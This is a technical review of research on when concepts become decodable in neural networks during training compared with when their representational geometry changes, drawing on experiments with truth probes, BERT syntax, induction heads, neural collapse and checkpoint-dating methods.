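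A classifier that treats each count as its own category might still separate the two events, because it could succeed even if the representation of 40 were no closer to that of 41 than to that of 75. Fitting this classifier at each checkpoint would show whether the counts can be decoded before they line up in order.

Some small models have no sudden transition of this kind. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports that in three small transformers trained on artificial word categories, the overall geometric structure formed gradually from the start of training.

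*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) studied shallow transformers on tasks such as summing the numbers in a moving window, where performance stays flat for a long time and then improves abruptly. During the flat period, the activations for different tokens become nearly parallel, which would give a very low RankMe, but the models have often already learned a partial solution. A model can evidently learn part of a task while its representations are collapsed, as the early log-probabilities on Billa's algorithmic tasks also showed.

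### Facts first, truth much later

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest delay between two internal developments. The paper examines why a linear probe can often detect whether a language model is reading a true or a false statement.

Each training sequence has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France Paris Spain Madrid". Both attributes are correct in a share $\rho$ of the sequences and random in the rest. A false first pair such as "France Rome" therefore means that the attribute after "Spain" is random too, and a model that can detect the false pair can assign "Madrid" a lower probability.

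In the main experiment, a one-layer transformer learned 512 such facts from sequences that were 99% true. It memorised them within 1,000 batches, and at that point gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1 even after a false first pair. A linear probe could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. The separation appeared abruptly, at roughly the same time as the model became less confident after false pairs.

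The mechanism explains part of the order. In a simplified version of the model, attention adds a vector for the attribute that matches the subject and subtracts one for the attribute actually present, with a similar pair for the subject. These vectors cancel if the statement is true, but otherwise they remain and make the activation longer. Suppose the rest of the activation has a squared length of 2, and a mismatch adds 1. Layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a fixed length, then divides by $\sqrt{2}$ for true statements and $\sqrt{3}$ for false ones. An entry of 1 becomes 0.71 or 0.58 respectively, so a linear probe can separate the two.

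The model can't detect the mismatch until it has learned the fact, so facts had to come first. The length of the delay is more surprising. The paper's mathematical derivation doesn't explain this length, because it assumes the order by taking two training steps on the first attribute and then one on the second.

The example also shows how much the estimated date of a concept's formation can depend on the probe. Before normalisation, the simplified model's representations of true and false statements already differ in length, but no linear probe can separate them. A researcher using a linear probe at that point would conclude that the model had no concept of truth, while one using a probe sensitive to length would find one.

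Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases when they trained small transformers with two to nine layers on simple English sentences. The phases overlap in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table shows how often the model completed a fact correctly and how well a probe distinguished true preceding statements from false ones (an AUC of 0.5 is chance).

| Step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC |
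|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Factual recall reached half its final value at about step 5,000, and the probe was halfway from chance to its final score at about step 10,000. The ratio is about two, compared with more than seven in the small model. The untrained network's AUC of 0.38 suggests that random error alone can move this score by 0.1 or more, so the early values are too noisy to give a precise date. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing throughout Pythia's training. They found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, so the two models may reach it in different ways.

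### A concept that prompts can't reach

In the truth experiment, the model began to use the new representation about when it became decodable. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) reports that models gained an ability well before they ordinarily used it. These models generate images, so the timing may not carry over to language models, but the experiment shows that judging by behaviour can date an ability too late.

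Park and colleagues trained diffusion models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and then asked for small blue circles. With plain prompts, some of the five runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and the others never did. They then tried adding the component for "blue" to the model's internal representation of the prompt, or exaggerating the colour in the prompt itself. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000.

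To find out what the model learned after that, they put the prompt-processing part of a finished network into earlier checkpoints. Checkpoints from about the point in training where the other methods first worked could then draw small blue circles from a plain prompt. So most of what the model still had to learn was how to connect the prompt to concepts it could already combine.

The same gap appeared with photographs of faces and did not close in two million steps of training. The internal intervention produced women wearing hats after about 500,000 steps, but plain prompts never did.

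This matters for probing because researchers usually record activations on ordinary inputs. If those inputs don't yet activate a concept, a probe may miss it, even though the model can use the concept when something else activates it. Researchers usually worry about the opposite problem, that probes find information a model doesn't use.

However, the later change in these models did not sharpen the concept itself. If the prompt-processing module from the end of training works in a step-6,000 checkpoint, the rest of the network can't have reorganised much in between.

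### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues changed BERT's training objective to see whether one development depends on another. BERT is a transformer that predicts missing words from the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may connect "nests" with "ugly" and another may connect it with "builds".

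In ordinary training, these heads formed suddenly, at the start of a steep fall in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, began to rise sharply soon afterwards. To test whether the second event needed the first, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(i,j)$$

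The sum covers all pairs of grammatically connected words, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between them, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three random seeds.

| Syntactic attention | Loss on missing words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
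| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The model trained with syntactic attention suppressed throughout never showed the sudden improvement in grammar. It still kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing, which would score 50%. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical abilities to develop is therefore somewhat too strong.

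The promoted model had an even higher loss than the penalised model, but its grammar was as good as the ordinary model's. This suggests that the penalty didn't simply make the whole model worse. However, grammatically connected words tend to be close together, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. Penalising attention between unconnected words at the same distances would show how much of the effect is specific to syntax.

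When Chen and colleagues promoted syntactic attention, the attention structure still began to appear before the model's grammar began to improve. But grammar started improving before the structure had finished developing. The improvement evidently depended on some of the structure, but did not require it to be fully developed.

They also varied how long the suppression lasted. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the attention structure recovered fully and formed earlier than usual. After prolonged suppression, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never happened, even with the penalty gone. Lifting the penalty at around step 6,000, when a suppressed model abruptly improves by some other strategy, produced the worst models. Interrupting a development can therefore have lasting effects of its own. An experiment that delays a concept and finds a late change in geometry would need to rule out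 this kind of disruption as the cause.

### Supplying part of a circuit

An experiment can also supply a component early instead of blocking it. If the later event then happens sooner, the lack of that component had been delaying it. If the timing hardly changes, the delay had another cause.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) applies this to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They depend on a head in an earlier layer that attends from each token to the one before it. In ordinary training, the complete circuit appears abruptly.

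The study replaced parts of the circuit with perfect versions during training, a technique called clamping. One clamp makes a first-layer head always attend to the previous token. Another makes a second-layer head attend only to the correct label in the context, as a perfect induction head would. A third supplies the copying step by turning that head's attention to each label directly into the model's output.

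Most versions of the previous-token clamp made the transition only slightly earlier or later. The exception was clamping every head in the first layer. So the previous-token step is part of the circuit, but learning it doesn't seem to be what normally delays the transition. Checkpoints alone could easily suggest otherwise, because if the previous-token head always appeared shortly before the induction head, it would look like the cause of the transition.

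The clamp also makes the later steps slightly easier to learn, because in an ordinary network the next layer has to separate the head's output from other information. The small shifts in timing could come from either this side effect or the clamp's intended effect, which is another reason not to read much into them.

### Changing the data or the optimiser

Other interventions keep the training objective the same and change the data, the size of the initial weights, or the weight decay. These changes can also alter the order of the events or remove one of them.

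| What the researchers changed | What followed | Did the order survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition: no weight decay or other regularisation | The model memorised but didn't grok | The second event disappeared |
| Modular addition: more training pairs | Training and test loss fell together | No, the delay vanished |
| Truth experiment: share of true sequences raised to 99.9% | True and false separated later | Yes |
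| Truth experiment: all sequences true | True and false never separated | The second event disappeared |
| Image models: greater contrast between red and blue | The models learned colour sooner | The order of colour and size depended on their relative contrast |
| Image models: colour word hidden in half the prompts for red triangles | Exaggerated prompts worked after about 1,000 steps; plain prompts failed in three of five runs after 2,000 | Yes |
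| Line-break model: smaller initial weights | The transition came later | Not a test, since the curve and the ability arrived together |

In modular addition, the order depends on a shortage of data. With enough training pairs, the model has no long period in which it answers those pairs correctly and the others badly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes later work by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits. They used this account to correctly predict "ungrokking", in which a network that had generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on a much smaller dataset. Liu and colleagues could induce or eliminate grokking by changing the size of the initial weights.

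If the order is this easy to change in a model trained on one task, the order reported for OLMo-7B may also depend on that run's data and settings.

The truth experiment also shows why a second stage can be slow. Recognising whether a sequence is true helps the model predict the second attribute, and Ravfogel and colleagues calculate how much. If there are very many possible attributes, the average saving in loss is

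$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of true sequences. When half the sequences are true, the saving is 1 bit per sequence. At 99% it is 0.08 bits, at 99.9% it is 0.01, and at 100% it is zero. The facts are useful in nearly every sequence from the beginning, while noticing a falsehood helps only in the rare false ones. A long delay between two abilities may therefore mean only that the second is worth less to the model.

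When 100% of the training sequences were true, the model didn't need to separate true from false, and it didn't do so when all its weights were free to change. The analysis suggests that attention learns to ignore the first pair because the pair is no longer informative. When the researchers fixed the attention so that the model had to take in the first pair, the separation appeared even with all-true training data. So the data alone don't determine whether the second development happens.

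### Blocking the later change

None of these interventions left concept formation intact while blocking later sharpening or layer migration. The truth experiment with only true sequences comes closest, since the model presumably still learns the facts and lacks only the later separation. But that separation is a second concept, truth, rather than a sharper representation of the facts.

An experiment on layer migration could go like this:

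1. Train a small transformer on text that includes invented categories, and find a setting where a probe can read them well before their best layer moves. Repeat the run with several random seeds.
2. Take a checkpoint from between the two events, with the optimiser's state, and make three copies of the run.
3. Let one copy continue as usual. In another, add a penalty whenever the categories become better separated at the destination layer than they were at the checkpoint. In the last, apply the same penalty to random groupings of the same words.
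4. Compare how well the copies predict text about the categories, and how much damage it does to delete the categories' directions at each layer.

The penalty could be

$$\lambda \max\left(0,\ \frac{D(t)}{s(t)} - \frac{D(t_0)}{s(t_0)}\right)^2$$

where $D/s$ is the distance between categories at the destination layer relative to their scatter, and $t_0$ is the step at which the copies begin.

If the penalised copy predicted text about the categories as well as the others did, the migration would be an unnecessary by-product. If it did worse than the copy with random groupings, the migration would be useful. The best layer might instead move to a neighbour of the blocked one, which would suggest that something is pushing the concept in that direction, but not to that exact layer.

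The penalty controls only the separation it measures. The network might store the categories at the blocked layer in a form that a linear measure misses, as with the lengths of true and false activations before normalisation. The deletion test has the same weakness if it uses linear directions, so the researcher should also fit a non-linear probe at the blocked layer.

To block sharpening in every layer at once, a researcher would also have to wait until probe accuracy was close to 100%. As with the two round clouds, stopping the separation earlier would prevent the concept from becoming more decodable.

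Training a model toward a geometric target is feasible, at least for one that is already trained. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) used the shape of the character-count curve as a training signal for LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to an existing model. It also tested other targets, including one that spaces the counts evenly along a straight line. Deleting the count's directions at layer 5 greatly increased the model's error in placing line breaks, while deleting random directions did not, so the model was using that representation. The migration experiment would use a similar signal to hold a geometry back instead of encouraging it.

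Finding a suitable model may be the hardest part. The reported migration in OLMo-7B took 400,000 steps, so each copy would need to train on well over a trillion tokens. A smaller model would need less compute, but it might show no migration to block. Reblitz-Richardson examined OLMo-2 checkpoints and found no migration for moral meaning.

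## Theories that predict an order

A theory of training could explain why one change comes before another and when the order should reverse. Several theories derive an order, but it is often the order in which two different concepts form, or the order of changes in weights instead of activations.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) analyse a network simple enough to solve exactly. Its input identifies an item, such as a canary, and its output is a list of properties, such as "can fly". One weight matrix, $W^1$, connects the input to a hidden layer, and a second, $W^2$, connects the hidden layer to the output. The network has no non-linear step, so its prediction for input $x$ is $W^2W^1x$.

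One of their examples has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The animals can move, the plants can't, and each item also has a property of its own. Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between items and properties into modes. Each mode links a division of the items to the properties that distinguish them. One mode links the division between animals and plants to moving, and another links the division between the canary and the salmon to flying and swimming. A mode's singular value $s$ measures its strength in the data. The broad division is usually stronger because it involves more items.

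If $a$ is the strength of a mode that the network has learned so far, then

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the starting strength and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The curve is S-shaped. Each weight matrix learns at a rate proportional to the size of the other, so progress is slow while both are small, then fast, then slow again as $a$ approaches $s$. Setting $a = s/2$ gives the time at which the network has half learned the mode:

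$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

With $\tau = 1$ and $a_0 = 0.001$, the network has half learned a broad distinction of strength 3 at time 1.33 and a finer one of strength 1 at time 3.45. A network with a single weight matrix would have half learned both at about 0.69, so the order depends on depth as well as on the data. Saxe and colleagues show that the order can also reverse, because finer categories that differ enough from one another can have the larger singular values, and the network then learns them first.

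The theory predicts that *animal* forms before *bird*, but not that *bird* becomes decodable before its geometry changes. The position of item $i$ along a mode in the hidden layer is $\sqrt{a(t)}\,v_i$, where $v_i$ is fixed by the data, so $a(t)$ alone determines how the mode changes. The model also has no noise, so a perfect probe could tell the canary from the salmon at the start. If we add noise one tenth as large as the final distance between them, probe accuracy reaches 75% at time 1.46 and the distance reaches half its final value at 2.90. This gap again arises because accuracy saturates. The theory also can't predict that a mode's direction will change, because its solution assumes that each direction stays fixed throughout.

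It does predict one later change in geometry, the opposite of sharpening. The table gives distances in the hidden layer for the same strengths, 3 for animals versus plants and 1 for the canary versus the salmon.

| Time | Centre of animals to centre of plants | Canary to salmon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 0.32 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.76 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
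| 6 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.2 |

The animals form a tight cluster by time 2, and the cluster loosens as the network learns to tell them apart. A researcher who measured only the cluster's tightness might conclude that the concept *animal* was deteriorating, even though the distance between animals and plants never falls.

The exact solution requires a very small learning rate, small starting weights of similar size in both layers, and nearly uncorrelated inputs. A transformer trained on text meets few of these conditions. However, Saxe and colleagues point to an earlier simulation of a non-linear network that also separated animals from plants first, so the order may hold in cases where the exact solution does not.

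### Neural collapse

The clearest model of sharpening after formation comes from image classification. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed 21 combinations of network and dataset well past the point where the network classified almost every training image correctly. They call the period after that point the terminal phase of training. During it, four things continue to happen in the last layer:

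1. The activations for images of one class shrink towards their mean.
2. The class means become equally long and equally far apart, with the largest angles that equal spacing allows.
3. The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
4. The classifier's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, and the lines from its centre to any two means are 120 degrees apart. For $C$ classes the cosine of this angle is $-1/(C-1)$, so with ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees.

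Training keeps changing a network's weights after its answers are right, because the loss can still fall. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 when shown a cat has classified it correctly, but its loss is 0.51. Raising the probability to 0.99 cuts the loss to 0.01.

Here the concept is the class label, the test for its formation is training accuracy, and the geometry is the tightness and spacing of the class clusters. However, Papyan and colleagues mostly observed the order rather than deriving it. Their theorems assume tight clusters with evenly spaced means and prove that the third and fourth properties follow, but they don't derive when tightening starts. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that signs of collapse appear before the terminal phase and develop gradually. This looks more like one long process that continues after accuracy has reached its maximum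 than like two stages.

Tightening on the training data may also be a poor guide to how a network handles new examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse did not appear on test images for one standard network, and that in several settings more collapse on the training images went with worse test performance. In the original study, test accuracy rose during the terminal phase in 18 of the 21 combinations, typically by a fraction of a percentage point. It fell in the other three, two of which used ImageNet, the largest dataset.

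### Why next-token prediction is different

A language model is also a classifier, with every token in its vocabulary as a class. But in *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) explain that next-token prediction meets none of the four conditions under which researchers normally expect collapse. They trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories.

| Usual condition | Wu and Papyan's language models |
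|---|---|
| The classes outnumber the dimensions by at most one | 29,233 tokens in 64 to 1,024 dimensions |
| Every class has the same number of examples | An average of 16,000 per token, with a standard deviation of over 32,000 |
| The same input always has the same label | "Once upon a time" is followed by a comma only three-quarters of the time |
| Training continues past zero error | One to ten passes through the data |

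The ambiguous contexts are the most basic obstacle. After "Once upon a time", even a perfect model that always picks the comma is wrong a quarter of the time, and its average loss can't fall below 0.56. Examples followed by a comma also share the same activation as examples followed by something else, so neither class can shrink to a point. Because training error never reaches zero, there is no terminal phase for the sharpening to follow.

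Wu and Papyan still found partial collapse across 230 models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. In larger and longer-trained models, activations that preceded the same token were grouped more tightly, and the means of these groups were spread more evenly. The models' predictions also agreed more often with the nearest-mean rule. Direct alignment between the means and the classifier's weights did not improve consistently with scale.

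Most of these comparisons are between separate models, so they don't show what happens within a single training run. Wu and Papyan do note that the scatter within classes levels off earlier than the other measures, as it did in an earlier study of small image networks. If that holds in general, classes finish tightening before their means finish spreading out, and "sharpening" refers to two changes that finish at different times.

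A separate test compared 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of their training data. Agreement with the nearest-mean rule accounted for 49% of the variation in validation loss, and scatter within classes for 19%. Collapse therefore seems related to how well a model predicts, not only to its size, though this is a correlation in one small architecture.

Neural collapse is also a poor model for a concept like *bird*, because the classes are individual next words and *bird* is a category of them. If the last layer collapsed completely, all contexts that come before "robin" would have the same representation, but it would be as far from the one for "sparrow" as from the one for "hammer". A clustering score for animals would then be close to chance. Whether training sharpens or blurs the geometry of *bird* at that layer depends on how far it pushes individual words apart.

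Li and colleagues reproduced the RankMe phases in a small linear model that did have unequal classes and too few dimensions, but the order was again between classes, with common classes before rare ones.

### A threshold for splitting into clusters

Neural collapse describes where training ends up. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, tries to predict, without labels, when structure first becomes available. The method attaches a probe to a network's activations but doesn't let the probe influence the network. The probe is a mixture of $K$ spherical Gaussians that share a precision $\beta$, one divided by their variance.

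Suppose all $K$ centres start at the mean of the activations. Whether they stay there depends on the curvature of the probe's loss. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the activations in direction $i$, the curvature for moving the centres apart in that direction is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\beta}{K}\left(1-\beta\sigma_i^2\right)$$

While this is positive, moving the centres apart raises the loss. When it becomes negative, the loss falls if they separate. That happens first in the direction with the most variance, at the critical precision

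$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\max}^2}$$

If the largest variance is 4, then $\beta_c$ is 0.25. Clouds wider than that fit the data best when they coincide, while narrower ones fit better when they separate. Yang defines concept emergence as this kind of change, called a bifurcation, in which one stable state gives way to others.

Both $\beta$ and $\beta_c$ change during training. Yang proves that they must cross if $\beta$ starts below $\beta_c$, eventually stops falling and stays above some constant, while $\beta_c$ eventually stops rising and ends below that constant. These conditions are close to the conclusion itself, since a curve that starts below another and ends above it has to cross it. Yang acknowledges that the proof is essentially a continuity argument and emphasises the claim that real training meets the conditions. Real training doesn't always meet them. In image models trained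 on CIFAR-10, $\beta$ was already above $\beta_c$ at the start, and in models trained on CIFAR-100, $\beta_c$ rose again after the crossing.

A more serious problem is that the threshold isn't tied to any particular concept, or even to clusters. A single cloud of activations with variances of 4, 1 and 1 in three directions has a $\beta_c$ of 0.25. If the centres are at the same point, the maximum-likelihood $\beta$ is one divided by the average variance, or 0.5, so the probe is past its threshold even though there are no clusters to find. The same is true of any cloud that isn't equally wide in every direction. In layer 6 of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the largest variance is about 380 times the average, and Yang reports that a probe attached there starts above the threshold. The direction with the largest variance could reflect word frequency just as well as *bird*.

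The theory predicts a delay between when $\beta$ crosses $\beta_c$ and when the centres visibly separate, because they move apart slowly while $\beta$ is only just above $\beta_c$. Yang uses this delay to explain grokking. In small transformers trained on modular addition, $\beta$ crossed $\beta_c$ within 60 steps in every run. With the strongest weight decay, the model generalised at about step 8,900. With a tenth of that weight decay, it generalised at about step 147,000. With no weight decay, it had not generalised by step 50,000.

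The experiments show convincingly that weight decay affects the delay, but the threshold explains less of it. The runs without weight decay had the highest ratio of $\beta$ to $\beta_c$ and never generalised. Yang describes the relation between weight decay and delay as an empirical fit for this task, not a prediction of the theory. The theory's equation also describes the probe's centres, and since the probe can't affect the network, their instability can't make the network generalise. When networks did generalise, the scatter within classes fell by about four orders of magnitude over a few hundred steps, at roughly the same time as test accuracy jumped.

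### What the sparse autoencoder test dates

*Feature Lottery?* takes its title from an experiment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Yang trained SAEs with 2,048 features on layer 6 of the same Pythia model for 20,000 steps and scored each feature by its purity, which is the share of the 100 tokens that activated it most strongly that belonged to their most common part of speech. A feature whose top 100 tokens were 82 nouns and 18 other words would score 0.82.

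Yang ranked the features by purity at step 1,000, 5% of the way through training. At the end of training, the top tenth had an average purity of 0.82 and the bottom tenth 0.47. Randomly chosen tokens would score 0.22. Features chosen without any ranking are a fairer comparison, and they averaged 0.58 in the one run for which Yang gives the figure.

| SAE training step | Rank correlation with final purity |
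|---|---|
| 46 | 0.03 |
| 261 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 |

Yang places the bifurcation at step 261, where the scatter within classes peaks. The correlation rises around then, but Yang accepts that most of the final ranking is still unsettled at step 1,000. A feature that scores highly both at step 1,000 and at the end of training may also have changed meaning, for example from firing mainly on nouns to firing mainly on verbs.

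The training steps in this experiment are those of the SAE. Pythia's weights were frozen throughout, so its representations of nouns were the same at every step. The result shows that an SAE's features partly settle early in the SAE's own training. It doesn't show when Pythia learned to distinguish nouns, or whether their geometry changed afterwards. Testing that would require training SAEs to convergence on many Pythia checkpoints.

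### Word meanings first, attention later

The last of these theories derives an order in which parts of a transformer change during training. Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, study a one-layer transformer that sorts texts into two classes and starts with random weights of a very small size $\varepsilon$. In this model's attention layer, the query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine which words the layer draws on, and the value matrix, $W_V$, determines what it takes from them.

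At the start, the attention scores contain the product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so they are of size $\varepsilon^2$ and every word gets almost the same weight. The output is then the average of the word vectors, multiplied by $W_V$ and the two feed-forward matrices, and is of size $\varepsilon^3$. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the output only through terms of size $\varepsilon^5$, so their gradients are smaller than those of the value and feed-forward matrices by a factor of about $\varepsilon^2$, which is one ten-thousandth if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Those matrices therefore learn while $W_Q$ and $W_K$ hardly change.

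During this first stage, $W_V$ aligns with a single direction set by the data:

$$v \propto \sum_i y_i \sum_j X_{i,j}$$

Here $X_{i,j}$ is the vector for word $j$ of text $i$, and $y_i$ is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. If the classes are texts about birds and texts about fish, $v$ is the sum of all the word vectors in the bird texts minus the sum in the fish texts. Chen and Luo call the alignment condensation. They prove that it happens if certain signs and angles among the weights are already favourable at some point, a condition they check by experiment but don't derive.

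The theory also assumes that the value and feed-forward matrices have nearly stopped changing when the second stage begins. The query and key matrices then start to change, and they approach low rank once rescaled to a fixed size. This rank collapse can happen without any singular value shrinking before the rescaling. If a matrix has two singular values of 1, and one grows to 100 while the other stays at 1, the rescaled matrix is close to rank one. The collapse is in the weights, so it is different from the falls in RankMe, which measures activations. Chen and Luo report seeing both stages in one-layer and multi-layer transformers, on synthetic and real data.

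The first stage contains a weak version of "formed, then settled". The model's output is on the right side on average as soon as the combined weights have a positive effect, while the alignment with $v$ is complete only in the limit. But a limit always comes last, so a prediction of this order could hardly fail.

More usefully, the theory predicts which distinctions a model can learn first. Suppose "The dog chased the cat" belongs to one class and "The cat chased the dog" to the other, and the word vectors don't encode position. The two sentences contain the same words, so they cancel exactly in $v$, and the first stage can learn nothing from them. Texts about birds and texts about fish contain different words, so they don't cancel. Reblitz-Richardson's OLMo-2 probes detected single-word distinctions before grammatical word order. But word cues alone could explain that result, and OLMo-2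 is a much deeper network that may not start from weights small enough for the theory to apply.

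## How checkpoint analyses can get the order wrong

Any study that tests a prediction about order has to date changes from checkpoints, and the same few errors can put the wrong change first, whatever the study measures. Most of these errors take little effort to avoid.

### Dates that are really intervals

Suppose a researcher has checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 but none in between, and a probe for *bird* fails at the first and succeeds at the second. The concept became decodable after step 1,000 and by step 2,000, a kind of date statisticians call interval-censored. If the representations of birds and fish also move apart between those two checkpoints, the researcher can't tell which change came first. Either could have preceded the other by up to 1,000 steps.

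If the separation first shows at step 4,000 instead, we know that decodability came first, but not by how much. The concept might have become decodable at step 2,000 and the clouds separated at step 2,001, a gap of one step, or the two might have happened at steps 1,001 and 4,000, a gap of 2,999. Reporting that the separation came 2,000 steps later would be wrong in most of the possible cases.

How wide the intervals are depends on how the checkpoints are spaced.

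| | Every 1,000 steps | Doubling from step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints needed to reach step 128,000 | 128 | 8 |
| Interval for a change just before step 2,000 | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Interval for a change just before step 128,000 | 1,000 steps | 64,000 steps |
| Cost of dating changes before step 1,000 | many more checkpoints | one more per halving |

Even spacing suits slow changes late in training, such as layer migration, and doubling suits the crowded early period. Pythia combines the two.

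Researchers can also find the right interval by binary search. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to date when Pythia models first completed certain prompts correctly. They tested a middle checkpoint, discarded the half of the run that couldn't contain the change, and repeated. This takes about eight tests instead of 154, but works only if a model keeps succeeding after its first success. They report that this held for their prompts, but the method would fail for a score that rises and falls.

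Sampling two measures at different densities also biases their apparent order. Suppose both measures change at step 2,050, but a researcher records the first every 100 steps and the second only at steps 2,000 and 4,000. The first change appears at step 2,100 and the second at step 4,000. For one model, Billa had accuracy at 206 checkpoints but RankMe at only 76, and notes that coarser sampling can shift the RankMe minimum by a few hundred steps.

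Dense sampling can also get the order wrong if the measure is noisy. Suppose a probe has a 5% chance of passing its threshold by luck at any checkpoint before the concept exists. Over 20 such checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The noisier of two measures will therefore tend to give the earlier date. Requiring three successes in a row removes most of these false alarms.

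### Four rules for dating the same curves

Deciding when a curve changed requires a rule for picking the training step, and reasonable rules can give different answers about which of two curves changed first. The example below uses two invented measures.

| Step | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
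| Measure B | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

| Rule | Date of A | Date of B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value above 0.2 | 2K | 4K | A |
| First peak | 2K | 8K | A |
| First value at least half the maximum | 8K | 4K | B |
| Steepest rise per doubling of steps | 16K–32K | 2K–4K | B |

Each rule depends on a different part of the curve. A fixed threshold gives early dates to measures that start high, as probe accuracy does in an untrained network. The first-peak rule can date a small bump. The half-maximum rule depends on where the run ends. If training had stopped at step 16,000, the maximum of A would have been 0.60, its half-maximum date would have been step 2,000, and A would have come first. The steepest-rise rule depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. If the rise is measured per step instead of per doubling, A rises fastest between steps 1,000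 and 2,000, and the order reverses again.

The order can depend on the rule used to date each change. In the smaller of Wang and colleagues' models, changing the rule for Concept Energy cut the number of concepts in which it came first from 11 to 4. Researchers can test for this by applying the same rule to both curves where possible, then repeating the comparison with the other rules. If the order holds under only one rule, the safest conclusion is that the two changes overlap.

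### Can a metric create a sudden change?

Researchers have argued about a version of this problem since 2023, when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claimed that the choice of metric produced many of the "emergent abilities" of language models, meaning abilities that small models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) summarises their claim as saying that progress on the same task looks sudden under non-linear or discontinuous metrics but smooth and predictable under continuous ones.

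*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest form of the mechanism. Let $Z_s$ be a continuous score for a model of size $s$, and let the benchmark count a success only when the score passes a threshold $\tau$:

$$A_s = \mathbb{P}\{Z_s > \tau\}$$

Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean rises steadily from 0 to 6 while $\tau$ stays at 3. The success rate goes from 16% to 84% in the middle third of that rise.

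The argument was about model size, but it applies equally to training steps, where the effect it describes can create a false order. Suppose a model has to produce ten tokens correctly, and its chance $p$ of getting each one right rises steadily from 0.5 at the start of training to 1 at step 10,000. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is $p^{10}$.

| Step | Chance per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
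|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.70 | 3% |
| 6,000 | 0.80 | 11% |
| 8,000 | 0.90 | 35% |
| 9,000 | 0.95 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 100% |

The chance of getting each token right is halfway through its rise at step 5,000, but the share of fully correct answers doesn't reach 50% until about step 8,660. A researcher who compares a probe scored on single tokens with behaviour scored on whole answers would find the probe ahead by more than 3,000 steps, even though only the per-token chance changed.

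The debate has since moved to a middle position. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations during single training runs. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* adds that what a score means compared with the task's baseline matters as well as the metric's mathematical form.

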